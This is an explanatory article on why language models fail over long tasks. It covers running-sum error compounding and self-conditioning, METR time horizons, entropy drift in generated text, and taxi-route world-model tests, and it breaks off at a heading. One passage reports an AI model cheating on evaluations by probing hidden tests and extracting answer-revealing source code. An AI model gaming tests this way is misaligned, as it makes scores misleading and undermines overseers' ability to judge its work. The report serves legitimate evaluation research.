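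Suppose the dictionary gives 34 for "apple", −12 for "chair" and 57 for "river". If the words arrive in that order, the correct totals are 34, 22 and 79. A model that answers 34, 23 and 80 has made one mistake, on the second turn. Its third total is also wrong, but the step from 23 to 80 correctly adds 57.

Turn accuracy counts such a change as correct, so this model scores two out of three. Step accuracy applies the same rule to each look-up and each addition, and it equals turn accuracy when each turn has one word. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given point. This run succeeds at a length of one and fails at every greater length, even if the model later reaches the right total by chance.

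Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and three Gemma3 models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Each turn contained one word, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

At a constant step accuracy of 99%, the chance of an error-free run would have fallen below 50% only at turn 69. For it to fall below 50% by turn 15, a model's accuracy on turns with no earlier mistake must average less than 95.5%. The first turn may be a poor guide to the rest because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary. But this can't be the whole explanation, because turn accuracy kept falling as the runs got longer. The assumption of a constant $p$ therefore fails even on a task where every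 turn follows the same rule.

Larger models kept the running sum correct for many more turns, even though the small models already had all the knowledge they needed. Taking a majority vote over several answers from a small model barely helped, so the larger models' advantage does not come only from averaging out random slips.

The number of steps doesn't determine success by itself either. When the researchers kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many words came in each turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns. Gemma3-12B did best with either very small or very large turns.

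### Edited histories

The fall in turn accuracy could have two causes. The conversation gets longer, and models may use long contexts less effectively. The conversation also fills up with the model's own mistakes, which may make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

Ordinary runs cannot separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of errors in it, since late turns have both. Comparing runs with many early errors to runs with few doesn't isolate the effect of errors either, because a confusing dictionary could cause mistakes both early and late. The researchers therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline since the first turn with an error-free history comes from length, and any further decline as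 they add errors comes from the errors, since the length stays fixed at 100 turns.

Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even with a correct history, and it dropped further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Scale helped only with the first decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the researchers added mistakes.

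The training objective may explain self-conditioning. Next-token training teaches a model to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain more of them. If so, self-conditioning is the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, applied to bad examples. The experiment shows that errors in the history cause new errors, but it does not show that the training objective is the reason.

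Self-conditioning also violates the assumption of independent errors, but it cannot explain the 15-turn result, because task accuracy depends only on the first mistake, and before it the history contains no mistakes to condition on. The horizon-free bound for deterministic experts uses the same observation.

Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on 5% of turns after that. It completes 100 turns without error 37% of the time, as often as a model that always errs on 1% of turns. But it averages about 2.5 mistakes per run, compared with 1 for the other model. Self-conditioning therefore matters most on tasks that tolerate mistakes or allow them to be repaired, and a horizon length based on task accuracy does not measure its effect on those tasks.

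Many tasks for software agents are of this kind. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimate that the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are weaker evidence than the edited histories, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it.

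Gemma3-12B performed much better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything needed from earlier turns, but a coding assistant may still need information from the start of a project. Telling models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the check.

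### Thinking before answering

Reasoning models, which Sinha and colleagues call thinking models, learn through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate work before they answer. In the edited-history experiment, the thinking versions of Qwen3 did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations, which may weaken the tendency to continue in the style of a history that contains errors. These models also don't keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context, and the researchers found that the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributed. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough to remove the effect.

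In a second test, the researchers gave each model a list of words in a single turn and searched for the longest list whose values it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get past six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

Under the simple formula, completing 120 steps with 80% success would require a step accuracy of 99.81%, and completing 2,176 steps would require 99.99%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then account for an 18-fold difference in length. These figures should not be read as measured accuracies, because the formula assumes that errors are permanent. That assumption applies to the final answer, but a model that reasons at length can notice a mistake in its earlier work and redo the addition.

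The GPT-5 figure is not directly comparable to Qwen3-32B's 15 turns either, because in the single-turn test the model receives the whole list in advance and reports only one total, and the threshold is 80% instead of 50%. A transformer could also, in principle, learn to add the list in parallel instead of one number at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2×2 matrix multiplications, which probably do not allow this shortcut. The results were similar, and without reasoning the models could not multiply even two matrices.

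All these scores are for models from 2025. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a later study of models from 2026, suggests that written reasoning still matters a great deal. It tests models on 43 benchmarks without chain of thought, the intermediate text in which they normally reason. Without it, models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answer about half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this success rate without chain of thought has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

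### METR's time horizon

Most real work does not divide into equal, countable steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, an idea it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates this number. The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, and uses estimates for some tasks that have no reliable human times.

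An AI agent then attempts every task, usually six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. With $t$ for the human time, $h$ for the 50% horizon and $\beta$ for the steepness of the curve, it has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

At $t=h$ this equals one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

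The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon does not cover everything a person can do in two hours, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between fields. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

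METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. By this standard, GPT-5's sum of 2,176 numbers is a short task, since several people could each add part of the list. Horizon length in the running-sum test measures whether a model can repeat an easy operation reliably. METR's longer tasks also require the model to work out what to do next, so a model could improve greatly on one measure without improving on the other.

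### What the success curve implies about errors

If an agent failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, as the simple formula assumes, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than it would have with a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon. On eight-hour tasks, the constant rate would give it a 9% chance of success, while a logistic curve through the two published points gives 26%.

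METR's choice of a logistic curve could explain some of this difference, but repeated attempts support the same conclusion. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. An agent's failures depend heavily on the task, so running it again on the same task often doesn't help.

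Differences in failure rate between tasks can stretch the curve on their own, even if errors within each task are independent. Suppose an agent's success rate falls to 50% after 30 minutes of human work on half of all tasks, and after ten hours on the other half. Each half follows the simple formula exactly. When the evaluator pools them, the 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.7. GPT-5's ratio is therefore evidence against one failure rate for all tasks, but weaker evidence about whether errors within a task are independent.

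The shape of the curve matters most for users who need high reliability. The logistic curve through GPT-5's two points would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, and a constant rate would give about two minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend too much on the method and on any faulty tasks. METR expects the trend at higher reliability levels to be similar to those at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

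Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to linear. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

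### Measuring recent models

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. By 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. A model that solves nearly every task also fails too rarely to show at what task length its success rate would fall to half. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

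The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on what counted as success, because the model often cheated. For example, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, or extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

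| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these three results as a robust measurement. All three were calculated from the same runs, so this uncertainty comes from the scoring. An automatic test gives credit to any output that passes, so as models get better at finding ways to pass, the score becomes a weaker measure of whether they can do the work. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may also understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly.

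The trend over time is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If an error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if, for instance, METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

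Choices in the analysis affect estimates for newer models most. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the task suite introduced in January, the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. Models did less well where success depends on judgement. When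 METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The newest models had still improved on this work. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about ordinary tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates the horizons of newer models from their scores on other benchmarks.

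Some gap is likely, because METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Both the tasks and the standard of success inside a company differ from those in the suite, so a time horizon measured on self-contained software tasks doesn't guarantee how agents will perform there.

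## Generated text whose entropy rises with length

Scoring a running sum or a software task requires a known answer or a test, but stories and encyclopedia articles have neither. One statistical check works on such text without a grader by comparing the model's uncertainty as it generates text with how well it predicts text that people wrote.

### Entropy calibration

The entropy of a next-token distribution is the average of minus the logarithm of each token's probability, weighted by those same probabilities. Log loss averages the same logarithms, but weights them by how often each token comes next in human text. Suppose a model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, its entropy is

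$$0.7\times0.357+0.2\times1.609+0.1\times2.303\approx0.80$$

If people choose these words 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the log loss is also 0.80. If they choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the log loss is 1.12, so the model is overconfident. At 90%, 5% and 5%, the log loss is 0.52, so the model is underconfident.

For whole texts, let $\hat p$ be the model and $p^\star$ the distribution of human text. The entropy and the log loss at step $t$ are

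$$H_t=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat p}\left[-\log\hat p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right],\qquad L_t=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^\star}\left[-\log\hat p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right]$$

A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generated text equals its log loss on human text, with both summed over all steps. The two formulas differ only in whether the text, including the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, comes from the model or from humans. A model can therefore have the right amount of uncertainty after every human-written prefix but too much after prefixes it generated itself.

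### The drift in early models

Braverman, Chen and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). They gave each model a passage of real text, had it generate more than 500 continuations, and took the entropy at the 700th word as its long-run value. They reported this entropy as perplexity, the exponential of the entropy in nats, which one can read as the number of equally likely next words. Two of the models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read.

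| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Same measure on generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2 was in effect choosing among 24 words when it continued human text, and among 61 once it had written several hundred words itself. (OpenAI had not released GPT-2's data, so the first figure comes from New York Times articles.)

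Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on the drift. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average extra log loss per token compared with the true distribution, $M$ the vocabulary size and $T$ the length. They first mix a little random text into the model so that no sequence has a probability near zero. The gap between log loss and entropy per token is then at most

$$\sqrt{2\epsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{T}\right)$$

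The proof uses the square-root limit on score gaps from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about $T\epsilon$ for a whole text. With 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001 limits the gap to about 1.5 nats. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 gives a limit of 15.3 nats, which is useless because entropy can't exceed $\log M$, or 10.8 nats.

An example from the same paper shows that a better proof would not help much. In it, a model writes exactly like a person, except that at each of 1,000 steps it has a 0.001 chance of switching permanently to random words. This flaw raises the model's loss on human text by at most about 0.001 nats per token. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, the model's entropy is about 3.7 at step 100 and 7.9 at step 1,000. The model fails in states that human text almost never contains, like the car that never returns to the road.

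### A correction that does not raise perplexity

Braverman and colleagues correct the drift by raising the probability of each whole sequence to a power and rescaling:

$$\hat p_\alpha(y)=\frac{\hat p(y)^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}$$

They choose the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text. Since $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, neither the log loss nor the perplexity can go up. The log loss of the new model is $-(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p^\star}[\log\hat p]+\log Z_\alpha$, and its entropy is the same expression with the average taken over the new model's own text. At the best $\alpha$, the derivative of the log loss is zero, which happens exactly when the two averages of $\log\hat p$ are equal, so the entropy equals the log loss.

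The difficulty is $Z_\alpha$, a sum over every possible sequence. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about $10^{4699}$ terms.

The temperature setting in ordinary language models looks similar but works on one token at a time. It raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature $\tau$ below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature always increases the entropy of a single prediction, but caution that this may not hold for generated text.

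Lowering the temperature at each step can raise the entropy of whole texts. Suppose a text begins with A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. There are 1,000 equally likely endings after A and only one after B, so the total entropy is 4.8 nats. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and renormalizes them, which raises the probability of A to 0.69 and the total entropy to 5.4 nats. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of whole texts instead raises the probability of B to 0.998, because each text that begins with A has a probability of only 0.0006, compared with 0.4 for the one that begins with B.

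As a practical substitute, Braverman and colleagues adjust each word's probability according to how uncertain the model would then be about the following word. This lowered the perplexity of an LSTM's long generations by almost 20 points. Their proof for this version covers only one generated word after a human-written history, so only experiments support the improvement over long texts.

### Larger models

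*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether the drift seen in GPT-2, a small model by current standards, disappears with scale. It covered 19 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human text and wrote up to 1,024 more. The texts were Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming problems. For each model and dataset, the study compared 5,000 generated samples with 5,000 human texts.

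Log loss on the human texts stayed flat or fell slightly from the first token to the last, while the entropy of the generated texts rose. On articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. The calibration error was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large had an error only about 11% smaller. For code, the power was about −0.3, so a model ten times as large had about half the error. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved faster than the older two, with a power of about −0.13 on text. Cao and colleagues suspect that their developers finished pretraining on cleaner, less varied data, but most have not published the details.

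Misspecification is one possible source of such drift. Cao and colleagues propose another, which is that rare tokens derail the model. In their simplified setting, the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^a$, and a model that generates a token it saw only once in training produces high-entropy text from then on. After training on $m$ tokens, the chance of generating such a token at any step is proportional to

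$$m^{1/a-1}$$

For the code dataset, $a$ is 1.5, so ten times the data cuts this chance by slightly more than half. For stories, $a$ is 1.114, and reducing the chance tenfold takes about ten billion times as much data. More text always brings more words that occur only once.

The predicted powers are fairly close to the measured ones, but three datasets are weak evidence for a law. For Wikipedia, $a$ is 0.918, and at that value the formula implies that more data makes the drift worse. However, the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires $a > 1$, so it doesn't strictly apply to Wikipedia.

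Experiments with decoding rules support the idea that rare tokens cause the damage. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens much more likely. With top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until they cover a set share of the probability, a Qwen3.5 agent fixed none of 100 software issues. With a rule that keeps the same few tokens at any temperature, it fixed 51. At a temperature of 1, the choice of rule made little difference.

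### Stability and diversity

Developers have long kept generated text from becoming incoherent by lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. Both methods raise log loss. Suppose people choose three words at exactly the rates the earlier model gave them, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.8 changes the model's probabilities to about 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. Entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.68, but log loss rises from 0.80 to 0.82 because people still use the rarer words as often as before. Top-p sampling with a 90% share removes the third word, which makes the log loss infinite because people still use that word.

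Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human text, since a model can only score well if it gives some probability to everything people write. Losing diversity matters when users sample many answers and combine them, or when developers generate training data. If the third word leads to the only correct solution, the probability that at least one of 20 samples includes that word is 88% at a temperature of 1, 75% at 0.8, and zero with top-p.

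Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, also lowered entropy and raised log loss in most of their tests, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception, perhaps because its tokenizer was set up incorrectly. This trade-off helps explain how chat models write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift.

Too little entropy also causes problems, because the text becomes repetitive. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) sampled short texts from GPT-2 at a range of temperatures and classed each as repetitive, incoherent or coherent. The coherent share peaked at 82% at a temperature of 0.8 and was below 25% at 0.6 and 0.9. Larger models have a wider range of usable temperatures, but they also get stuck in loops. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026),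 Qwen3 Next 80B fell into endless loops at temperature 0 in 4.8% of responses with 200,000 tokens of context and in none with 32,000. Raising the temperature gets reasoning models out of many loops, but Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) call this a stopgap in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* because it doesn't fix the underlying learning errors and the reasoning stays needlessly long.

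Cutting off unlikely tokens doesn't fully prevent decay either. When Roush and colleagues made models write 16,000 tokens of fiction at a temperature of 1, the quality ratings another model gave them fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every truncation rule. But they had disabled the end token, so some of this decline may come from stories that had to continue after they were finished.

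### Calibration without the cost

Cao and colleagues prove that the trade-off is not inevitable. Their method approximates the whole-sequence correction one token at a time. It gives each candidate token a probability proportional to

$$\hat p(y_t\mid y_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\,e^{-\alpha_t F}$$

where $F$ is the future entropy, meaning the total entropy of everything the adjusted model would write after that token. In the example with A and B, $F$ is 6.9 nats after A and zero after B. Setting $\alpha_t=1$ gives B 99.8%, the same as squaring the probabilities of whole sequences.

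The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it chooses the $\alpha_t$ that minimises log loss on human text, then trains predictors of the future entropy for use at the step before. If the predictors have an average error of at most $\delta$ and the search for each $\alpha_t$ stops within $\epsilon$ of a zero gradient, the total gap between entropy and log loss over $T$ steps is at most

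$$2T\delta+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\,\epsilon$$

and the log loss is no higher than the original model's.

The theorem assumes that one can train such accurate predictors efficiently, which nobody has tested. The algorithm also needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token, which means 50 million predictors for 1,000 steps and a vocabulary of 50,000. Its running time is polynomial, unlike that of the exact correction, but Cao and colleagues call it impractical. The proof shows that no statistical limit forces developers to give up diversity for stability.

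### Reports of low and falling entropy

Some studies seem to contradict this rise in entropy. For *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) had 18 models write essays on about a thousand subjects, such as countries and apple varieties. He estimated that their text had an entropy of 0.62 bits per word at temperatures up to 1, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for spoken.

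This need not conflict with entropy that rises with length. Most of these were chat models, and instruction tuning would be expected to give them low entropy. A thousand essays written to the same instruction also resemble one another more than the texts in a mixed-genre corpus do. And Scharringhausen treats each source as having constant entropy, so his method cannot detect a change between the start and end of a text.

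He also measured a different quantity, counting short patterns in the finished text, with contexts of up to six symbols, instead of using the models' probabilities. GPT-2's perplexity of 23.7 corresponds to about 4.6 bits per token, far above any of his figures. He acknowledges that the samples were too small for the longer contexts, and at a temperature of 1.5 his estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true entropy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence even about the average level.

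*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) is a harder case because it did use model probabilities and found that entropy often falls as the output gets longer, in both base and tuned models. Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 90% and computed entropy after removing the excluded tokens, whereas Cao and colleagues measured the drift in full distributions. If rare tokens cause the drift, removing them at every step could reverse it, and self-conditioning could then make the text increasingly predictable. No one has run both measurements on the same models and prompts to confirm this.

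### What the comparison misses

This audit requires only human texts of the relevant kind, samples from the model and access to its probabilities. A growing gap shows, without anyone having to read the output, that the model is generating from histories unlike those on which the log loss was measured. Outsiders cannot always run the audit because many commercial models do not expose their full probabilities.

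A model's average entropy can match its log loss even when its texts fail in opposite ways. If half of the texts loop at 0.5 nats per token and the other half are gibberish at 5.5, the average is 3, which would match a log loss of 3. The spread across samples would reveal the problem. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from one Qwen2.5 model by entropy and found repetition or copied training text at the low end and nonsense at the high end.

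Fluent but false text is harder to detect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to a person's true birth year and one wrong year, while human texts always give the true year. The model's entropy and log loss are both 0.69 nats, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong half the time. Cao and colleagues describe their medium-entropy excerpts as high quality, but one says a television show debuted on 13 August and dates an event on "the following evening" to 19 August.

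## Taxi routes in Manhattan: valid next turns and an incoherent map

Entropy calibration cannot detect fluent but false text. Where a domain has complete rules, one can compare what a model would generate after a given history with what the rules allow. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for street directions in Manhattan. The researchers trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn, and nearly every predicted turn was legal. But a map drawn from the models' complete routes contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers forced a detour at one turn in ten, two of the three models almost never produced a valid route.

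### Street directions as a finite automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each current state and token. A forbidden token leads to a reject state with no exit, so a sequence is valid if it never enters that state.

In the taxi problem, the tokens are eight compass directions and an end token. A state is a pair of the current intersection and the destination. The destination has to be part of the state because the end token is legal only there. The dataset has 4,580 Manhattan intersections, which gives about 21 million pairs. If one-way streets lead only north and east from an intersection, "north" moves the taxi to the next intersection and "west" leads to the reject state.

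Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of valid continuations from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set of continuations that model $m$ can generate after the sequence $s$. The model recovers the automaton if

$$L^m(s)=L^W(q)\quad\text{for every state } q \text{ and every sequence } s \text{ that leads to it}$$

This definition concerns which continuations are possible, not how likely they are, so a model could meet it and still choose poor routes.

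Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every valid history, it gives non-zero probability to all the legal next tokens and no others. A sequence is valid when each token is legal given the tokens before it, and the model can generate the sequence when each token has non-zero probability given the tokens before it. So if the legal tokens are exactly those with non-zero probability at every step, the model can generate all the valid sequences and no others.

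Perfect next-token predictions guarantee perfect whole sequences here, but the theorem requires agreement after every valid history, including those that never appear in the training data. A test set covers only a sample of valid histories.

### A model that ignores the board

Being almost right at every step guarantees much less than being exactly right. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal as long as its column has room. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, regardless of earlier moves, has no information about the board. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

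The same model almost never generates a complete legal game. Each of the seven columns would have to receive exactly 1,000 of the 7,000 discs, which has a probability of about one in 100 billion.

### Continuations that distinguish two states

Testing single moves cannot reveal this failure because many different boards allow the same next moves. Suppose two positions on a six-row board differ only in the first column, which holds two discs in position A and five in position B, and every other column has room. All seven moves are legal in both positions. Dropping two more discs in the first column is legal in A but not in B, so only a continuation of at least two moves can tell the positions apart.

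The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two different states have such a continuation, provided the automaton has no redundant states. The Myhill–Nerode boundary between A and B is the set of continuations that are valid from A and become invalid from B only at their last token. It contains both "first column, first column" and "first column, third column, first column". Continuations that are valid from both states form the interior, which can be very large. For one pair of boards, Vafa and colleagues count about $8.8\times10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves that do not distinguish the two boards.

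Building a test from this requires a rule for which tokens a model accepts, since a neural network gives every token at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold of 0.01. The model's own boundary between any two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ is then the set of continuations that it accepts after $s_1$ but rejects after $s_2$ only at the last token.

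The compression metric uses two different routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the true boundary is empty and the model's should be too. The researchers sample 30 continuations after the first route and check whether the model accepts all of them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects even one token. Compression precision is the average pass rate.

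The distinction metric uses routes that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$, where the true boundary is not empty. It has two parts:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{true boundary continuations that the model accepts after } s_1 \text{ but not after } s_2}{\text{all continuations in the true boundary}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{model boundary continuations that are valid from } q_1 \text{ but not from } q_2}{\text{all continuations in the model's boundary}}$$

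Both metrics are necessary. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts the same continuations after every history, so it would score a perfect 1 on compression but 0 on distinction recall.

Compression is a very strict test. If each of the 30 continuations independently has a 2.3% chance of containing a rejected token, half of all pairs fail, since $0.977^{30}\approx0.5$. If the continuations are 50 tokens long, that is about one rejected token in 2,000. A score of 0.5 can therefore come from a model that treats the two routes almost identically.

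### Three kinds of training route

The New York taxi records list where each ride began and ended but not the turns in between, so Vafa and colleagues generated the routes. One dataset used the shortest path for each ride. A second used the shortest paths under 50 different sets of street lengths, randomly increased to imitate traffic. The third consisted of random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination, the turns and an end token.

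The researchers trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on origin-destination pairs absent from its training data. Between 96% and 99% of the whole routes the models generated were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, also identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

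| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The length of the continuations strongly affects the compression score. When Vafa and colleagues checked only one token after each pair of routes, the random-walk model scored 100% instead of 50%.

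How far the model fell short of recovering the automaton also depends on the threshold, which the researchers had to choose. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the random-walk model's compression from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller set of trials, while distinction recall fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the model now accepted many illegal turns. No threshold gave a perfect result, so the conclusion that the model had not recovered the automaton still holds.

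Part of the shortest-path models' shortfall comes from their objective. Legal turns that lead away from the destination almost never occur in their training data, so training with log loss makes the models give such turns a very low probability. But recovery requires the models to accept these turns. Even a model that reproduced the shortest-path data perfectly would therefore miss some of the true boundary.

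### Drawing the map

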